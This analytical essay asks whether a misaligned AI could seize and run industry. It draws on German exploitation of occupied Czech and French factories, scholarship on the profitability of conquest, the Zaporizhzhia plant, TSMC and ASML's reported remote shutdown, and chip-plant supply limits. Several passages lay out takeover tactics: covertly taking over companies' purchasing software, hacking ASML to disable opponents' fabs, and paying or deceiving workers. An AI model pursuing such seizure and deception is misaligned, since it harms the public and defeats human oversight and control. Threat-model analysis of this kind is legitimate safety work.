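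A Czech light tank shows how quickly a seized factory can become useful. Czechoslovakia had ordered 150 in July 1938, but none had entered service when the Germans arrived. The Germans told the manufacturer to keep building them, and it built more than 1,400 for Germany by mid-1942. By then the tank was too small to carry a gun that could stop the Soviet T-34, so the factories put other weapons on its chassis. Vehicles based on the design made up about one in seven of Germany's tanks and similar tracked vehicles during the war.

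*Occupation Industrial Policy in the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia* (Fabianková, 2024) describes how the Germans controlled Czech factories by appointing trustees to the most important ones, putting Germans on company boards, fixing wages and obliging everyone to work. Companies could no longer decide what to make or how many people to employ. But Hitler understood that he could exploit the Czech economy only if it stayed stable, so most managers and workers kept their jobs. Between 1941 and 1944 the Czech lands had 9–12% of the industrial workers in Greater Germany and produced roughly a tenth of its industrial output.

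Czech workers resisted at first, striking for higher pay as prices rose. The authorities banned strikes in June 1939 but raised wages, and the strikes soon died down. From 1940 courts treated a strike as sabotage. Reinhard Heydrich, who took charge in September 1941, had hundreds of Czechs executed while giving arms workers extra rations. Output per worker fell, but the number of workers rose by 25–70% in almost every strategic industry. *Arms production in the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia*, a doctoral thesis, finds that Škoda made more arms as the war went on, and that as Germany lost factories elsewhere, it relied more on the company.

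Germany got much less out of occupied industry where the owners had time to prepare. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 large factories east and wrecked many of the mines and power stations it had to leave behind. An AI would therefore benefit greatly from taking a factory before its owners knew they were losing it.

### French industry

After defeating France in June 1940, Germany charged it 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the German authorities could spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008). They used much of the money to buy French goods. French manufacturers could therefore fill German orders, pay their workers in francs and stay in business, while the French state bore the cost.

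Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. By 1943, half the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Countries under German occupation or influence made or paid for about a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials.

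Most of these French workers stayed in France. Germany also put prisoners of war to work in its own factories and conscripted 649,000 civilians, together about 10% of the French labour force. The draft partly backfired, because many young men went into hiding to avoid it and some joined the resistance. Persuasion by familiar leaders caused less trouble. The Germans let Marshal Pétain, a French hero of the First World War, remain head of state because he kept the population passive, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*.

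The Germans also damaged the economy they were exploiting. They took 92% of France's oil and cut off 40% of its coal, which French factories needed. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008), in *How much can a victor force the vanquished to pay?*, calculate that the payments required a severe cut in French consumption, even without counting the labour draft and lower real wages. French industry could deliver so much partly because French people consumed less.

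An AI could copy some of this without an army. If it controlled a company's accounts, it could place orders and pay wages, and the employees would have no reason to ask who was giving the instructions. But French managers knew German troops were nearby, and an AI that people recognised as an enemy would need an equally frightening threat to keep them working.

### Liberman on ruthless occupiers

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argues that an occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society if it is ruthless enough to suppress resistance and make people cooperate. This contradicts what political scientists used to assume, which was that modern nationalism had made conquest unprofitable because an occupied people would strike, sabotage machines and work slowly. An industrial society is in some ways easier to control than a rural one, because city workers who lose their wages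 and ration cards can't grow their own food. Cameras and computer records also help the authorities watch people, though the same technology helps resisters communicate.

Liberman measures how much of a conquered economy the conqueror can add to its own. If a country spends 60% of its own output on a war and extracts 30% of a conquered neighbour's, the neighbour's economy is worth half as much to the war effort as an equal amount of the conqueror's own. After comparing his cases, Liberman concludes that a conservative estimate is to count a conquered industrial country as worth half of a committed ally of the same size.

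Liberman's cases are the German occupations in both world wars, the Japanese empire, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, and the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr in 1923. In the Ruhr, miners and railwaymen refused to work for the occupiers, and the occupation did not pay at first. Liberman blames the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. But the German government was also printing money to support the strikers, so they could refuse to work and still eat. An AI that relied on wages to keep people at work would have the same weakness if a government offered to pay them to stay at home.

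His calculation leaves out the cost of winning the war, and he accepts that conquest is usually unprofitable once that cost is included. This omission matters less here than it would for a government deciding whether to invade, because a misaligned AI that had already captured a factory would care mostly about what the factory could still make.

### Brooks on production spread across many countries

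Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that Liberman has refuted the idea that occupied people always resist effectively. He doubts Liberman's wider conclusion, partly because of how Liberman chose his cases. An occupier can extract goods only from a country it has managed to conquer, and a country that puts up a weak fight may also be easier to control afterwards. Germany's exploitation of France doesn't show that it could have exploited Britain. Liberman's only case after 1945, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, is also his weakest. According to one report, Moscow was still subsidising its East European allies by $17 billion a year in 1988.

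Brooks's main argument is that factories now often depend on parts made in other countries. A conqueror who captured a country with a car industry used to get nearly everything needed to build a car. Now the engine may come from one country, the body panels from another and the transmission from a third. Someone who captures only the transmission factory has to build the missing plants, convert other ones or buy the parts from abroad. Foreign companies will probably soon stop dealing with him, because he might confiscate their property and a counterattack or sanctions could cut off deliveries.

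Skilled work is also harder to compel than simple work. A guard can see whether a labourer is shovelling coal, but not whether an engineer staring at a screen is solving a problem or wasting time. If a conqueror ships the machines home, they may be worth much less without the people trained to run them.

Brooks reasoned mainly from how companies organise production, and no advanced economy had been conquered recently enough to test his argument. A dispute in 2025 gave it some support, although nobody used force. The Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. Nexperia packaged about 70% of the chips it made in Europe in China, and China blocked their export. Carmakers began running short within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. It had legal authority over the company and its European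 plants, but not over the packaging in China.

How far this applies to an AI depends on whether people know it has taken over. Foreign suppliers abandon a conquered factory because they know it has been conquered. If an AI had quietly taken over a manufacturer's purchasing and planning software, deliveries would keep arriving. It could also take over companies in several countries without moving an army across any border. But once people discovered it, it would have all the problems Brooks describes, probably in more countries at once.

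### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022. It is Europe's largest, with six reactors and a total capacity of about 5,700 megawatts, and it had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. The Ukrainian staff, who numbered around 11,000 before the invasion, kept it running under armed guard.

They did so for six months, and most of the electricity still went to Ukraine. Fighting repeatedly damaged the power lines, and operators shut down the last working reactor on 11 September 2022. From then through the end of 2025, the plant sent no electricity to the grid and instead drew power from it, because pumps must keep cooling the fuel even in a reactor that isn't running. In autumn 2025 it lost outside power for about a month and depended on diesel generators.

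A lack of expertise is a poor explanation for this, because the Soviet Union designed these reactors and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, runs many of the same type. But many of the plant's staff had left, and in early 2024 Rosatom barred those who refused to sign contracts with its new operating company. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that about 4,500 people then worked there. The reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water had also drained after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023.

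Russia has therefore held the plant for years without getting useful electricity from it. This is good evidence that a captor needs safe power lines and cooling water as well as the building and its staff. It is weaker evidence about a plant far from any fighting, where Russia might well have restarted the reactors. An AI could take control of a plant without a battle, but people who discovered this could then attack the power lines.

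### Disabling Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those that run large AI models. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable". He said they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and help in diagnosing faults.

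The most critical supplier is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines use light to print the finest patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. Each machine produces its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and needs frequent maintenance with parts from ASML. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had told officials it could disable its machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC declined to comment.

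These statements don't establish how completely or for how long the plants would stop. Liu predicted that they would fail without foreign help, but he didn't say that TSMC had a plan to destroy them. The reported shutdown applies to EUV machines, so older production lines might keep working. An invader could try to cut the connection before ASML used it to shut the machines down, but that would also cut off ASML's help. Both companies have an interest in making an invasion look pointless. Still, Taiwan's intelligence chief argued similarly in October 2022 that nobody needed to blow up the factories to keep them from China.

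Electricity would be a problem too. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, generates more than 40% of its electricity from natural gas, and has usually stored only about 11 days' worth of gas. A blockade could therefore stop the plants without damaging their machines.

A remote shutdown would protect the plants better from an army than from an AI. China would have to invade openly, so everyone would know when to use the shutdown. An AI that had taken over TSMC's planning software might give no such warning. If a remote shutdown exists, an AI might also break into ASML's systems and use it to disable the plants that supply its human opponents, which it could do without knowing how to make a chip.

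### What experienced workers know

Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. Intel, an American chipmaker, became known for a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Its engineers couldn't be sure which details of an existing factory mattered, so they reproduced all of them in a new one, down to the length of the pipes.

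TSMC had trouble moving this knowledge even within the company. In 2023 it delayed production at its new Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough people there with experience installing such advanced equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan and sent American engineers to Taiwan to train. Production then began, and TSMC said the share of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan. Experienced people who want to help can therefore pass on tacit knowledge in a few years. A captor might need much longer if the plant's experts had fled.

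An AI that seized a chip plant might have an advantage over human captors, because these plants record huge amounts of data on temperatures, pressures and faults. It could search years of records for patterns that no engineer had noticed, and it might already be doing this for the owners. But some of the work depends on manual skill, such as seating a part without scratching it. An AI could guide a novice through this over a headset, but it would need more than the plant's records, which don't describe how the part should feel.

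### What people do in an automated factory

A factory is called automated when machines do most of the repeated steps, but it can still need a large workforce. Siemens says that machines and computers handle about 75% of the work at its electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, which makes control computers for other factories. The plant turns out roughly one product a second and still employs more than 1,000 people.

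Siemens says that a person puts the bare circuit board on the line and machines do most of the handling after that. Staff watch the machines, correct faults, change the line for new products and improve the process. Others bring in components and look after the building. Automation has mainly raised the plant's output, which grew roughly eightfold over about 25 years while the workforce stayed about the same size.

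Automated factories still need people for a few tasks per product, and production is hard to sustain without them. If a line has 100 machines and each jams on average once every 1,000 hours, a jam will occur about every 10 hours. If every jam stops the line and nobody is there to clear it, the factory will probably stop on its first day. The percentage of work that is automated is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI could run a plant alone. A better measure is how long the plant has run with nobody inside.

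Some plants do well on that measure. The Japanese company Fanuc has reportedly let robots make parts for other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. But people still supplied the materials, collected the finished parts and repaired whatever had broken. Most of the world's industrial robots depend on people in the same way.

### Whether poor production would be enough

An AI might not need production to be efficient. TSMC has to make chips cheaply enough to sell, and a factory where most chips were faulty would go bankrupt. A misaligned AI would have no customers or shareholders, so it could accept very low yields (the share of chips that work). It could also neglect the production of nearly all consumer goods, from shoes to cars.

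China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has shown that a poor production method can still be useful. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so it made advanced phone chips with older equipment. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for these processes and had less than a third of TSMC's yield. Its customers, mainly Huawei, bought the chips anyway because they had no better supplier. An AI could also draw chip patterns with an electron beam, which needs no EUV machine but can take hours or days for work that an EUV machine finishes in under a minute.

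Low yields would matter surprisingly little. About 60 of the largest AI chips fit on one wafer. If a captured plant processed 1,000 wafers a month and only 5% of the chips worked, it would make

1,000 × 60 × 0.05 = 3,000

working chips a month. An AI that ran on 100,000 chips and lost 9% of them a year would need only 750 replacements a month. Even this dreadful plant would make four times as many as it needed.

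The calculation assumes that the plant has everything it needs, and that is where the argument is weakest. Poor equipment reduces output, but a missing ingredient stops it. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts of each input available, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the amounts needed for one wafer, then the number of wafers is

min(x₁ ÷ a₁, x₂ ÷ a₂, …)

A plant with enough silicon for 10,000 wafers but enough photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) for 200 can finish only 200. Photoresist comes mostly from Japan and usually expires within a year, so a large stockpile would be of limited help. The largest AI chips also need special memory, most of it from South Korea. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had its own experienced engineers and could still buy many foreign machines and materials, whereas an openly hostile AI could probably buy none.

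Germany had little oil during the Second World War, so it made fuel from coal in expensive plants that no ordinary business would have built. This inefficient production helped to keep its armed forces going for years. From May 1944 Allied bombers attacked the plants, and by September Germany's production of aviation fuel had fallen by more than 90%. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the war, but could no longer fuel enough of them. An AI that made only a few critical goods could likewise survive on inefficient factories, but would be vulnerable to anyone who worked out which few mattered most.

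### What would run out first

An AI could also postpone the problem by using what already exists. Companies have bought millions of AI chips, which last much longer than the fuel that powers them. The table gives typical figures for equipment that nobody attacks.

| Item | How long it lasts without new supplies |
|---|---|
| Diesel for a data centre's backup generators | At least 12 hours under the Uptime Institute's certification standard, and often one to three days |
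| Oil in a generator that runs continuously | Two or three weeks before a mechanic should change it |
| Uranium fuel in an American nuclear reactor | 18 to 24 months between refuellings, according to the US Energy Information Administration |
| AI chips | About seven years until half have failed, at the rate calculated below |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years, though the electronics that connect them usually fail sooner |

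The figure for chips comes from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model in 2024. Meta used 16,384 chips for 54 days and recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% would fail in a year. If an AI replaced none of them, the share still working after t years would be 0.91^t, or about half after seven years. This estimate may overstate early losses, since some chips work again after a restart, and understate later ones, as chips age.

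Meta's experience also suggests that a data centre can work around many faults by itself. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. An AI could likewise move its work from broken servers to healthy ones, and could keep running for years as the number of working servers fell.

Fuel would therefore run out first, then spare parts and other supplies for machines that wear out, and chips last. A chip plant would be almost useless in the first month, when the AI's survival would depend on power stations, pipelines and lorries. An AI with solar panels and batteries could last much longer without fuel, but its batteries, pumps and cooling fans would still wear out. A data centre without cooling has to shut down within minutes or hours, even if its chips still work.

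### How many people an AI would still need

Few people directly keep an AI running. A data centre with 100,000 modern AI chips uses roughly 150 megawatts. Perhaps 100 to 200 technicians and guards could look after it, and a gas power station big enough to supply it might need about 30 workers. An AI could plausibly pay or deceive that many people for a while, particularly if they thought they were working for an ordinary company.

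Those people depend on many others. Gas workers have to maintain wells and pipelines, line crews have to repair storm damage, and somebody has to make and deliver the pump seals. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people, and its suppliers employ many times more. The workers also have to eat, so an AI that planned to ignore consumer goods would soon have to keep farms, food factories and shops running. Germany could neglect these in France only because it could let French people go hungry and still rely on police to keep order.

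An AI that stayed hidden could rely on the existing economy for all of this, just as the agents inside Hugging Face used electricity that their victims paid for. An AI in open conflict would have to persuade or frighten thousands of people whom its opponents could also pay, protect or arrest. It would need fewer people as robots took over the work, but building those robots would take years of skilled human labour, and the workers would know that they were training their own replacements.
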